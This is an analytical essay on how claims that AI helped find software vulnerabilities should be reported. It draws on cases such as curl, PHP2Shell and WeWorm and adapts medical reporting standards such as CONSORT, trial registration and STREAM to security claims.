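# Reporting standards for claims of AI uplift in security research

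## What a claim of AI uplift in security research says

A claim of AI uplift in security research is a claim that an AI system made a difference in finding software flaws or building attacks that exploit them. Uplift is the difference between what people achieved with the AI and what the same work would have yielded without it or with an earlier tool. The baseline is whatever is used to estimate that alternative, such as a second team's results, last year's figures, or an expert's guess.

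Claims of AI uplift in security research are now routine. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free program for moving data over the internet that has many billions of installations. He wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that the project received hundreds of vulnerability reports within a few months of 2026, and that every one involved AI to some extent. Reports of invented flaws, once a serious problem, have almost disappeared since that spring. AI systems clearly find real flaws, but an outsider can seldom tell how much the AI contributed to a given find, or what the same people would have found without it.

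### From suspected flaw to public record

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability, roughly, as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. An exploit is a working method or program that does so. A possible flaw reported by an AI system is a candidate finding. It becomes a confirmed vulnerability once someone other than the AI has independently reproduced the misbehavior and judged it to be a security problem.

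Many candidate vulnerabilities can be reproduced but are then judged not to be vulnerabilities. In November 2026 an automated service from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, sent curl a message disclosing 45 "security vulnerabilities". According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), the maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and decided that three were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have introduced the flaw it warned about. The project had recently raised its bar for minor vulnerabilities, so a more lenient team might have confirmed more of the 45.

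CERT/CC, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, helps when the reporter of a vulnerability and the vendor, the company or project that maintains the software, cannot reach each other or cannot agree. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes the ideal case, in which the reporter writes privately to the vendor. The vendor verifies the report, acknowledges it and names a date for the patch. The reporter agrees to publish on the same day and may test the patch. Both sides draft public notices, called advisories, and exchange them for comment. The patch and advisories come out on the agreed date, followed soon afterwards by the CVE record, an entry in a public catalogue that gives the vulnerability an identifier. The period of agreed secrecy before the agreed date is called the embargo.

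CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* adds a last phase, deployment, in which the people who run the software install the fix. It also separates the finder of a flaw from the reporter. The two are often the same person, but the distinction seems more important when the finder may be a model and the reporter someone who has just read its output.

Projects handle vulnerability reports differently. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, described a team of seven who dismissed most reports quickly and worked with the reporter on the few valid ones. They added fixes for lesser flaws to the public code without mentioning security, and held back fixes for serious ones until about 48 hours before a release. Since October 26, 2026, curl has handled flaws of low and medium severity in public from the start, with no embargo. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl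 vulnerabilities in the open*, attributed this change entirely to the flood of reports.

### Models, scaffolds and runs

"The AI" in an announcement is usually a model plus a lot of other software. The model is the trained system, such as Claude or Google's Gemini, which takes in text and produces text. By itself it cannot open a file or start a program. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it prompts, tools such as a compiler or a debugger, memory, and sometimes other agents to check its work. A run is one attempt by a model and scaffold at one task. The transcript is the full record of a run, including every prompt, output, tool call and result.

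Most runs on hard tasks fail. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tried several models on 100 exploit-building tasks, described in a September 2026 post that appears in Willison (2026), *51 posts tagged “ai-security-research”*. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 gained full control over what the target program executed in 4% of trials, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 6%. Earlier models never did. At 4%, a team that starts fifty runs on comparable tasks can expect about two successes. Readers who see only those two cannot tell such a system from one that succeeds every time. To judge the system, they need to see the whole campaign, meaning all the runs and human work behind the claim, including everything that found nothing.

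### Existence, contribution and uplift

Suppose a small firm announces that its AI agent found a flaw in Pixlark, an image library, that lets an attacker take over a phone, and that the agent did in a weekend what takes an expert a month. (The firm and the library are invented.) The announcement contains three claims. The existence claim is that the flaw is real and has the stated impact. The contribution claim is that the AI, rather than a person or another tool, did a stated part of the work, here finding the flaw. The comparison of a weekend with a month is an uplift claim, which is any claim that the AI made the work faster, cheaper, more productive or possible at all.

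Pixlark's maintainers open the firm's test image, watch the library run the attacker's code, and publish a CVE record. This establishes the existence claim, but the test image doesn't show what the agent contributed. The maintainers would have seen the same thing if one of the firm's engineers had noticed a suspicious function months earlier and told the agent which file to read, or if a fuzzer, a program that feeds software malformed input until something breaks, had produced the crash and the agent had only written it up.

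If the firm published transcripts showing that the agent chose the file, found the bug and built the test image alone, they would be good evidence for the contribution claim, but the month saved would still be a guess. A fuzzer might have reached the same line of code in an afternoon, in which case the agent did all the work but saved no time. Uplift can also be large when the AI finds no flaws itself, for example if an engineer finds one three weeks sooner because an AI wrote her test tools.

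A CVE record cannot settle these matters, and it requires only modest evidence that the vulnerability exists. Under the CVE Program's rules, the bodies that assign identifiers should do so on "reasonable evidence" of a vulnerability, and should lean towards assigning one when they cannot decide. They can later reject a record or mark it as disputed. A record can credit people, organizations or tools in an optional field, but must not do so in its description.

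Real announcements combine the claims much as Pixlark's finders did. In September 2026 the security firm Calif demonstrated WeWorm, a program that spreads from phone to phone through WeChat calls, even if nobody answers them. In the passage that Willison quotes, Calif wrote that its team, working with AI, needed about two days to find the bug and write a first exploit, and another week for the worm. It added that a worm at this scale used to take a larger team months, and that AI "can already do most of the work here". A demonstration can show that the worm works, but "most of the work" is a contribution claim with no unit of measurement. The estimate of months deserves some weight because it comes from people who know the trade, but it is about other projects.

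Uplift is easier to believe when the person could hardly have done the job alone. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how Otto, a reporter with no coding experience, used two free models to find, test and report a flaw in WPIDE, a WordPress plugin on more than 40,000 sites. The work took six hours. The outside party that received the report validated the flaw 24 hours later, and it now has a CVE record. Without the models, Otto would very probably have found nothing in six hours, so the baseline is near zero even though nobody measured it. But this is one novice who succeeded and wrote an article about it, and nobody knows how many others would fail with the same two models.

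### Who relies on such claims

Maintainers care most about whether a reported flaw exists. Assessing a single report takes them hours to days, according to Stenberg (2026), *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, so a false report wastes that time and delays work on the real flaws behind it in the queue. Wrongly dismissing a report is worse, because a real flaw then stays open. Uplift also matters to maintainers, because if AI has made a kind of flaw easy to find, others will soon find it too, and a long embargo protects users less than it once did. Maintainers may rush out a poor fix if they believe an inflated uplift claim, or keep a flaw secret that attackers already know about if they dismiss a true one.

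Buyers of security tools want to know whether a product will do for their code what it did for someone else's. AISLE (2026), a company that sells AI security analysis, advertised six new CVEs in curl as "more than 2x the nearest AI security platform". Its claims to have found real vulnerabilities are about as well supported as such claims get. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, counted 35 published curl vulnerabilities from roughly a year of the company's work. He also praised the "team of skilled humans" behind the findings, so a customer who buys the tool without those people may get much less. But customers who discount the tool too heavily will keep paying for slower audits and miss flaws it would have caught.

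A count of flaws can mislead buyers even when each flaw is real. *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*, by the security consultancy SRLabs, argues that a finding reduces risk only after maintainers accept it, merge a fix and release it, and users install the release. It cites a February 2026 note by Joe Malcolm, who looked up the three examples in Anthropic's announcement of more than 500 high-severity flaws. None appeared to have a CVE, and two did not appear in releases at the time. A missing CVE is weak evidence against a flaw, but buyers should ask, as Malcolm did, whether the other findings followed the same pattern.

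AI developers use contribution claims to decide how dangerous their models are. One of the two conditions for OpenAI's highest cybersecurity risk category, Critical, is that a model can find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them in many well-defended systems "without human intervention". On September 3, 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that GPT‑6 Astra had reached that category and that the company had strengthened its protections. The announcement describes the ability more loosely, as work "without a person guiding each step", which could still include a person guiding some steps. If testers steered a model at a decisive moment and nobody recorded it, the rating will be too high, and defenders may lose access to a tool they could have used. A rating that is too low gives attackers access to the same tool with weaker safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry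 body, advises companies to look for the bottlenecks in an attack where AI could provide "meaningful uplift", and they need a baseline to do that.

Governments mostly take such ratings from the companies. A day after OpenAI's announcement, ThaiCERT passed the Astra rating on to organizations in Thailand in *Preparing for Impact* (2026), as a reason to prepare for AI-driven attacks. An agency spends money and attention on the wrong threat if it acts on an inflated rating, and prepares too late if it ignores a sound one. Official statistics could go wrong in the same way. *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Google's finding that AI-discovered vulnerabilities are more likely to let an attacker run code remotely. That comparison requires classifying flaws as AI-discovered or not, which depends on contribution claims. Journalists make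 the same classification, as in Booth's *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* (2026), on the PHP flaws known as PHP2Shell.

### The load on those who check

A small group of volunteers and funded developers checks security reports for PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the web. Between July 1 and mid-October 2026, the team published 15 CVEs and closed 106 reports, about seven per CVE, that described no vulnerability, duplicated another report or did not reproduce, according to *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026). These figures cover all reports, not only AI-assisted ones, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate for AI. A backlog also remained, and some of the closed reports led to work that made PHP sturdier.

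Each of the 106 reports took up somebody's time, because a member of the PHP team reads every report and tries to reproduce the problem before the team gives a verdict. Daubois wrote that ruling out raw model output with a crash that does not reproduce takes as long as confirming a real bug. The team also uses AI models to trace how a reported attack works and to spot duplicates, but people make the decisions.

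Good reports also add to maintainers' workload. The maintainer of rclone, a file-copying tool, received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026, according to a comment that Willison reproduces. About three quarters contained something that needed attention. curl was getting three or four reports a week in September 2025 and about ten a day by late October 2026, as Stenberg noted in *Daniel's week* (2026). Nearly all of this labor goes into checking existence claims. A volunteer with that many reports has little reason, and no spare time, to find out whether the reporter or the reporter's model spotted the bug.

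### What existing rules cover

Existing rules cover parts of the problem. The CVE rules govern what counts as a vulnerability and who may assign it an identifier. Disclosure policies govern how people report a flaw and how long they keep it private, and OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* helps maintainers write them. In May 2026 an OpenSSF working group was collecting views on guidance and policy templates for AI-assisted reports, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). The group aimed to help maintainers spot and handle such reports, not to measure uplift.

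Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, present a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, though the name could be misread as covering flaws found with AI. They compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. The form has six required fields and up to 30 in all, and it can send one report to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. It covers a chatbot that reveals another user's data, but not a buffer overflow in curl that someone found with a chatbot's help, because that flaw is in curl.

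Part of the FLARE-AI research still applies here. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that a model's name alone doesn't give them enough to act on. "Claude", for example, covers several model families, versions and modes, which people use through a website, a programming interface or someone else's product. Most of the forms in the survey asked only for the name or left the other details to free text. Reports of flaws found with AI can be even vaguer. When curl received Anthropic's 45 findings, Stenberg did not think the company had officially said which model produced them.

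## What reporting standards achieved in medicine and science

Medicine had similar trouble with published drug trials. Readers often could not tell how researchers had assigned patients to groups, how many patients had dropped out, or whether the reported result was the one they had planned to measure. From the mid-1990s, researchers and journal editors introduced a checklist for trial reports, then compulsory registration of trials before they start, and later rules on sharing protocols and data. These measures made several kinds of misreporting much easier to catch, but it is less clear that they made misreporting rarer, and journals have enforced them poorly.

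### The CONSORT checklist and flow diagram

A randomized trial assigns people by chance to a treatment or to a comparison, such as a placebo. With enough people, the groups will be roughly alike, so a later difference in health probably comes from the treatment. This reasoning fails if a doctor can steer healthier patients into the treatment group, or if the sickest patients leave that group before the final results are measured.

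CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), first published in 1996, lists what a trial report should contain so that readers can check for such problems. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version, which has 30 items. Authors should explain, among other things, how they generated the random assignments and hid them from the staff enrolling patients, what the comparison group received, and what they changed after the trial began. For yes-or-no outcomes, they should give both absolute and relative effects, because a rise from one case to two and a rise from 100 to 200 are both a doubling.

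The 2025 revision added seven items, rewrote three and dropped one. Some of the new items cover data sharing, the authors' conflicts of interest, missing data, and how staff actually delivered the treatment and the comparison. A new section on open science brings together registration, protocols, data and funding.

CONSORT also includes a flow diagram showing how many people the researchers assigned to each group, how many received the intended treatment, how many dropped out and why, and how many the final analysis covers. In an invented example, a trial assigns 500 people to a drug and 500 to a placebo. In the drug group, 200 people quit, many because of side effects, and 180 of the other 300 recover. In the placebo group, nobody quits and 200 recover. Among people who finished the trial, 60% recovered on the drug and 40% on the placebo. Among everyone assigned to the drug, only 36% are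 known to have recovered. Researchers can still report only the 60% figure, but readers who have the diagram can calculate the 36% themselves.

A badly designed trial can satisfy every CONSORT item, because the checklist covers only how a trial is reported. Hopewell and colleagues warn against using it as a quality score.

The largest body of evidence on whether the checklist improves reports comes from a review of 50 evaluations, covering 16,604 trials, for Cochrane, a network that publishes systematic reviews of health research. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarizes the findings. In the main comparison, reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT were more complete than those in other journals on 25 of 27 measures, though only five of the differences were statistically significant at the reviewers' strict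 1% level. Reports in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to include an adequate explanation of how upcoming assignments were hidden (99% confidence interval 25% to 161%). The difference in reporting the flow of participants was not significant at the 1% level, although as many evaluations had examined it as had examined the hiding of assignments. Descriptions of the treatment were equally complete in both kinds of journal.

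Endorsing CONSORT probably improved reporting modestly, but none of the 50 evaluations was an experiment, so this evidence can't establish that endorsement caused the difference. Journals that endorse CONSORT may have had better editors to begin with, and reporting may have been improving everywhere. An enforced checklist might have a larger effect, since "endorsement" could mean no more than a sentence in the instructions to authors, and the reviewers could not find out whether editors checked compliance. Three of the review's five authors led the CONSORT group and a fourth worked for it, which is a reason for some caution, though they also wrote that reporting remained inadequate.

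### Registration before the first patient

Reporting checklists can't correct for trials that are never published. If companies publish the trials in which a drug works and shelve the rest, doctors will be misled even if every published report is accurate. According to *The ICMJE and URM*, a history of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), trial registration was meant to solve this problem. In September 2004 the committee announced that its journals would consider a trial only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The rule applied to trials that began recruiting on or after July 1, 2005 (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, *Is this clinical trial fully registered?*, 2005). A nonprofit had to run the registry, and anyone had to be able to search it for free. At first only ClinicalTrials.gov, run by the US National Library of Medicine,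 qualified.

When a registered trial never reports results, readers can see from the registry that they are missing. Readers can also see whether researchers switched outcomes, because each entry names the primary outcome, the main result by which the researchers will judge the treatment. Without such a commitment, researchers can measure many things and feature whichever came out best. If a drug has no effect on any of 20 independent outcomes, and each has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

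Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, two (8%) did. None of the earlier trials had been registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and all of the later ones had. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, so almost half might have been reported as successes if the researchers had been free to choose the outcome afterwards.

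The drop is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the design doesn't show how much of it came from registration. Only the later trials were registered, and all of them were, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some alternatives. About the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods (60% and 64%), so tougher comparisons don't explain the change. They could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new drug to add. The institute had also become much more involved in designing trials. They wrote that they could not call the link causal.

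The study is also not a test of the editors' rule, because it splits the trials at 2000, five years before the rule took effect. According to Kaplan and Irvin's table, 12 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before the 1997 law that created the registry. Those trials had probably enrolled many patients before they registered, so registration can't have made their researchers commit to an outcome at the start, though it may still have stopped them from choosing a new one at the end. Large trials also often fail to find a benefit for reasons other than registration. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, only 33 of 120 very large trials found a significant benefit on the primary outcome.

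Registration has become more common since the rule, but researchers can still get around it. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) followed 176 trials that researchers had submitted to the journal from 2019 to 2021 without registering them properly in advance. Most had been registered late, typically 193 days after the first patient joined. Journals eventually published 155 of the 176, and 96 of these appeared in journals that claimed to follow the ICMJE's recommendations. Only 24 of the 155 articles disclosed the lapse. *The BMJ* later began asking authors whether they had registered in advance. Of the 72 who had registered late and answered the question, 60 said incorrectly that they had registered in advance.

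Some of those authors may have been confused because US law allows registration up to 21 days after the first patient enrolls. The study covers one journal's submissions, so it can't give a rate for all trials, but it shows that authors can break the rule and still publish in respectable journals. The ICMJE has no mechanism for checking whether journals comply. Blanco and colleagues also found that trials whose authors mentioned CONSORT were more likely to have registered on time, but that may only be because careful researchers do both. Careful firms would probably also be the first to adopt a disclosure form for security claims.

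### Protocols, data and the COMPare project

A trial's registry entry is short, but its protocol sets out the full plan, and a statistical analysis plan states how the researchers will calculate the results. In *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) advise a trial's steering committee to approve the protocol before assigning any patients, and to record later changes with dates and reasons. A reader with the protocol can check whether the researchers dropped a planned analysis or moved the date of a measurement. With the raw data, outsiders can repeat the calculations, and some apparently fraudulent trials come to light only when outsiders inspect that data.

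Data sharing has been the least successful of these reforms. ICMJE's *Clinical Trials* requires a data sharing statement in any trial report submitted since July 2018, and a sharing plan in the registration of any trial that began enrolling in 2019 or later. Researchers can meet both requirements without sharing anything. Hopewell and colleagues report that data from most trials are not shared, and that many authors announced plans to share data during the covid-19 pandemic and then did not. Patient privacy is an obstacle, which some groups handle by releasing data only to approved applicants.

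In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked, as outsiders, all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each report with the protocol from before the trial or, where none was public, with the registry entry. All five journals were listed as CONSORT endorsers. The reports presented 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones correctly, and added an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes per trial. In 58 of the 67 trials, the discrepancies breached CONSORT.

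The COMPare team sent the journals 58 correction letters, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. Both said they lacked the space to print all planned outcomes, although their articles included unplanned ones. The *New England Journal* added that any interested reader could compare the documents, but each comparison took the COMPare team between one and seven hours.

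COMPare had no comparison group, so it can't show that CONSORT and registration failed to help. Reporting might have been worse without them. It also counted every breach of the rule, however small, and did not test whether the breaches changed a trial's conclusions. An earlier review that Goldacre and colleagues cite found that switching outcomes favored significant results in half the trials in studies that examined this. But COMPare does show that a journal can endorse a standard and routinely print reports that violate it. Dated plans are worth keeping because nobody could have found the discrepancies without them. The seven hours needed to check each trial would be a problem in security, where the overstretched PHP security team could not spend that long on each announcement.

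### CONSORT-AI, TRIPOD-LLM and STREAM

Medical researchers have since adapted these checklists to AI. CONSORT-AI, introduced in 2020 for trials of treatments that involve an AI system, adds 11 items to the 2010 version of CONSORT, according to *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*. TRIPOD-LLM covers studies that develop or evaluate large language models for medical uses such as diagnosis.

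Language models need their own checklist items partly because the same model can give different answers to the same question, and because its training data, which covers much of the internet, may include the test. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, a review of work in radiology, gives both as reasons why older AI checklists fall short. Both problems also affect security research, where a single successful run may be luck and a model that appears to find a flaw may be reproducing a published description of it.

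Some researchers follow the new checklists carefully. *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* includes a completed TRIPOD-LLM form that shows where in the paper each item appears. Other papers follow the checklists less consistently. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied the checklist to studies of kidney medicine and found that many omitted details of the prompts and few reported sharing their code. An audit like this can show what papers leave out, but not whether the checklist has improved them.

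The closest template for security claims is STREAM, a standard for the reports that AI developers publish about their models' dangerous abilities. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat the test is relevant to, how the testers built and graded it, how they drew out the model's abilities, the model's scores, the baseline, and the interpretation of the results. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. For the criterion on model version, half a point requires stating whether the tested model was identical to the released one and which safeguards were on. If the two models differed, the full point also requires an estimate of how far their abilities differ.

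McCaslin and colleagues also ask developers what results would have shown their conclusion to be wrong, and whether they wrote this down before testing. Developers can leave dangerous details out of the public report without losing points if they give those details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish that body's statement about them. Everything else must be in one document, so that readers don't have to search for it.

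STREAM would not fully cover claims of uplift. Its first version deals with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. McCaslin and colleagues expect that extending it to cybersecurity would be relatively straightforward, but they caution that it is not sufficient for studies that measure uplift in people. There is also no good evidence yet that STREAM changes what developers publish. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied it to three model reports that came out before the standard did. Later reports can be compared with those three, although any improvement might have other causes.

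### Items that security could adopt

The table adapts items from these standards to security claims. The last column is a proposal, since the original standards were written for studies of patients and benchmarks.

| Item and origin | Misreporting it exposes | Version for a security claim |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers at each stage (CONSORT) | Leaving out failures and dropouts | Runs started, runs finished, candidate findings, confirmed vulnerabilities |
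| Primary outcome fixed in advance, with later changes declared (registration, CONSORT) | Picking the best of many results | The goal of the campaign as first written down, and every change with its reason |
| Dates of registration and first enrollment (Blanco and colleagues) | Plans written after the results | Dates of the plan and of the first run |
| Comparison group as actually treated (CONSORT) | A weak comparison | What people or tools did without the AI, and how long they had |
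| Absolute and relative effects (CONSORT) | Big ratios from tiny numbers | Both counts as well as "twice as many" |
| Funding and conflicts of interest (CONSORT) | Influence by an interested party | Who paid, and whether the seller of the AI helped write the claim |
| Model version, safeguards and elicitation (STREAM) | Results from a different system than the one on sale | The exact model, its settings and its scaffold |
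| Results that would count against the claim (STREAM) | Claims that no result could weaken | A failure condition, written down before the campaign |
| Independent statement on withheld details (STREAM) | Using secrecy to hide weak evidence | A statement from someone who has seen the withheld records |

Reporting the numbers at each stage would probably do the most good for the least effort, because most teams could compile them from existing logs. For WeWorm, Calif's phone worm, readers would learn how many other apps and bugs the team had tried first. Conflicts of interest matter because many uplift claims come from companies that sell AI. In medicine, Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 75 studies in which industry-funded research reached favorable conclusions 34% more often than other research.

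### Where bug hunting differs from a trial

A clinical trial's eligibility rules define who can join, so doctors can judge whether the result applies to their own patients. Bug hunters pick software that looks promising and move on when it isn't. A success rate on targets chosen for their weakness doesn't carry over to other software, and no checklist can fix that, but the hunters can still describe how they chose their targets and list the ones they gave up on. Bug hunting also has no natural unit to count, as trials do with patients, because one run may last ten minutes and another three days.

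This opportunism need not prevent a team from stating a plan in advance. CONSORT lets researchers change their planned outcomes as long as they report the change and the reason, a point that several editors misunderstood in their replies to COMPare. A team that sets out to attack an image parser and finds a flaw in the network code has done nothing wrong. Its announcement should mention the original target so that readers know the team was searching widely.

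Public registration would work less well in security research than in medicine. Announcing a drug trial does not harm patients, but a registry entry that names a piece of software and a suspected weakness would tell attackers where to look. A security team would have to keep its plan sealed and later prove when it was written, or register only a general description. Either way, outsiders would be less able to notice studies that began but never reported results, which is part of what makes trial registries useful.

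Medical journals also had leverage, because researchers need publications and the editors of the leading journals could refuse to print unregistered trials. Governments added legal requirements. Even so, many authors evaded the rules, and journals that had promised to apply them often did not. A company that claims AI uplift can publish on its own website without an editor's approval, and the CVE Program has no reason to investigate who or what found a flaw. A voluntary standard for security would therefore start with less leverage than CONSORT had, and CONSORT's measured effects were modest.

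The latest revision of CONSORT took more than five years, from a meeting in January 2020 to publication in April 2025. The late-registered trials that Blanco and colleagues followed were published a median of 12 months after submission to *The BMJ*. Developers replace AI models within months, so if the supporting details for a security claim came out a year later, few people would still be using the system they described. The details have to come out with the claim, or as soon as the embargo ends. A checklist would last longer if it required the exact model version and settings than if it named particular models or prompting tricks, which would make it out of date almost at once.

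Speed also makes security studies easier to repeat than medical trials. Repeating a large heart trial takes years and thousands of patients. If a firm keeps its scaffold and the model is still available, someone else can use both to complete fifty new runs on the old, vulnerable version of the software within days.

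## Wording the claim so that it can be checked

A trial's primary outcome is useful because the trial can fail to reach it. Similarly, evidence does little to support a claim that no evidence could contradict. "AI found a critical bug" is hard to contradict. As in the Pixlark example, it would pass as true however little of the finding the AI did, and "critical" could mean that someone took over a real server or only that the flaw got a high score on a form.

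A checkable claim specifies the stage of the work, who or what did it, the comparison, and the limits of the result. The stage is easy to leave unclear, because "found" can refer to almost any stage.

| Stage | Complete when | "The AI did this" is false if |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the weakness | Someone can point to the code and describe what goes wrong | A person or another tool pointed the AI to it |
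| Proving it reachable | An outsider's input triggers the fault in software as people really run it | A person supplied the route |
| Building the exploit | The attack does the stated harm to a stated target | People wrote or repaired the decisive parts |
| Judging severity | Someone has rated the likely harm and given reasons | A person made the rating or had to correct it |
| Patching | Maintainers have merged a fix that stops the attack | Maintainers wrote the fix or replaced the AI's version |

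"The AI noticed the flaw" and "the AI noticed the flaw first" are different claims. If a person saw the flaw years earlier and nobody told the AI, only the second claim is false.

OpenAI already divides the work in a similar way. In June 2026 it listed the steps as "discovery, validation, severity review, disclosure, patch development, testing, and deployment", as The Hacker News (2026) reported. In November, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described an automated pipeline for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In one run, the pipeline validated 948 flaws that let a user with limited access gain more, and generated patches for them. The model use cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. Maintainers could prove this claim wrong by failing to reproduce the flaws. A careful reader can also tell from the wording that maintainers may not accept the generated patches,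 and that a flaw validated only by the pipeline is still a candidate finding.

### The history of PHP2Shell

PHP2Shell is the popular name for two flaws that PHP's developers fixed on October 21, 2026. Under the right conditions, each allows remote code execution, letting a stranger run code on a web server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes an out-of-memory flaw (CVE-2026-109618), which can arise when PHP reaches its memory limit, and a stale-state flaw (CVE-2026-109619), which can arise when an error leaves outdated information behind.

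People had come close to finding the out-of-memory flaw several times. Calif's *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* begins in 2004, when Stefan Esser, who now works with the firm's researchers, found an earlier remote vulnerability related to PHP's memory limit. In 2020 someone reported a seemingly harmless bug that also involved PHP running out of memory, but little came of it.

In 2024 the security firm Quarkslab audited PHP with money from the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public funder. A developer under contract to the PHP Foundation saw the first signs of the out-of-memory problem while fixing one of the issues from that audit, though Calif's history credits the auditors instead. According to the PHP Foundation, there was a theory that year about how an attacker might exploit the problem, but nobody found a concrete way to do it, and bugs with a clear impact took priority.

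PHP's security team drafted several competing fixes. Each risked breaking existing programs, creating a new way to crash servers, or forcing changes on many outside extensions. The team worked by consensus and struggled to choose, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed both the team's decision process and its lack of resources.

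Earlier in 2026, the Foundation worked with Alpha-Omega, which funds open-source security, to scan PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. On July 30, Calif began an audit under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI program that brings AI models and security engineers to open-source projects. Calif dates its discovery to August 1. On August 11, one of its researchers reported remote code execution with the same root cause as the problem from 2024. OpenAI reported that root cause the same day, independently according to the Foundation. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reported further attack routes on August 24, as did OpenAI on September 18. The fix became the Foundation's top priority on August 11 and came out ten weeks later, a day after word of the flaws leaked.

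### The headlines and the record

On the day of the release, *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) reported that researchers had found the bugs "partly with an OpenAI model" and presented this as proof that AI can uncover critical flaws "humans missed for decades". Two days later, *How an OpenAI model exposed a flaw* (Jacobson, 2026) did not mention the researchers in its headline. *PHP rushes out emergency patches for two critical bugs AI found first* (Constantin, 2026) gave more detail below its headline, reporting that Calif found the first flaw "with help from" OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

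The companies' own posts have the same gap between title and text. Wiz's announcement, *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026), has the headline "AI uncovers critical RCE vulnerabilities affecting 70% of the Internet" (RCE is remote code execution), which is a claim about noticing. Its text says that AI models had turned "a longstanding flaw into an exploit", which is a much better supported claim about a later stage. In the title of its *Patch the Planet* statement of October 21, OpenAI credited "agents" with uncovering critical vulnerabilities. It was more careful in the text, where it said that Calif identified "a critical flaw" using GPT-5.6 Sol, Wiz independently discovered both flaws, and PHP's maintainers led the fixes.

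Tom's Hardware ran two articles with nearly opposite emphasis. The headline of *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* goes on to credit "AI-assisted researchers" with turning a two-year-old bug into working exploits in two weeks. That is close to the Foundation's account, since Calif's report came 12 days after its audit began. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) puts the maintainers' earlier knowledge first. Both headlines are defensible for the out-of-memory flaw, because the first describes the exploit and the second describes the weakness.

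A cautious headline can mislead too. Wiz reported two critical PHP flaws, and Constantin lists the AI it used: its own Wiz Atlas, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol. EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Research Identified One of Two Critical PHP Flaws* (2026) follows OpenAI's sentence about Calif, and a reader would probably conclude from it that people found the other flaw without AI.

The table gives a verdict on the main wordings for each flaw.

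| Wording | Out-of-memory flaw | Stale-state flaw |
|---|---|---|
| AI uncovered it | Misleading: a PHP developer had seen signs of it, and Calif's researchers steered the search | Unsettled: Wiz used AI, but a person may have noticed the flaw |
| Humans missed it for decades | False of the weakness, apparently true of the route to remote code execution | Possible |
| The bug was known two years ago | True of the weakness only | Unsupported: the Foundation ties the 2024 signs to the other flaw |
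| Researchers using AI built a working exploit | Supported for Calif and Wiz | Supported for Wiz |
| AI found it before attackers did | Plausible, but nobody can confirm it | Plausible, but nobody can confirm it |

The word "decades" is doubtful even where "missed" is fair, because the oldest affected version that Tzadik and colleagues name is PHP 5.4, released in 2012. Elsewhere in the same post they wrote "more than a decade", which is safer.

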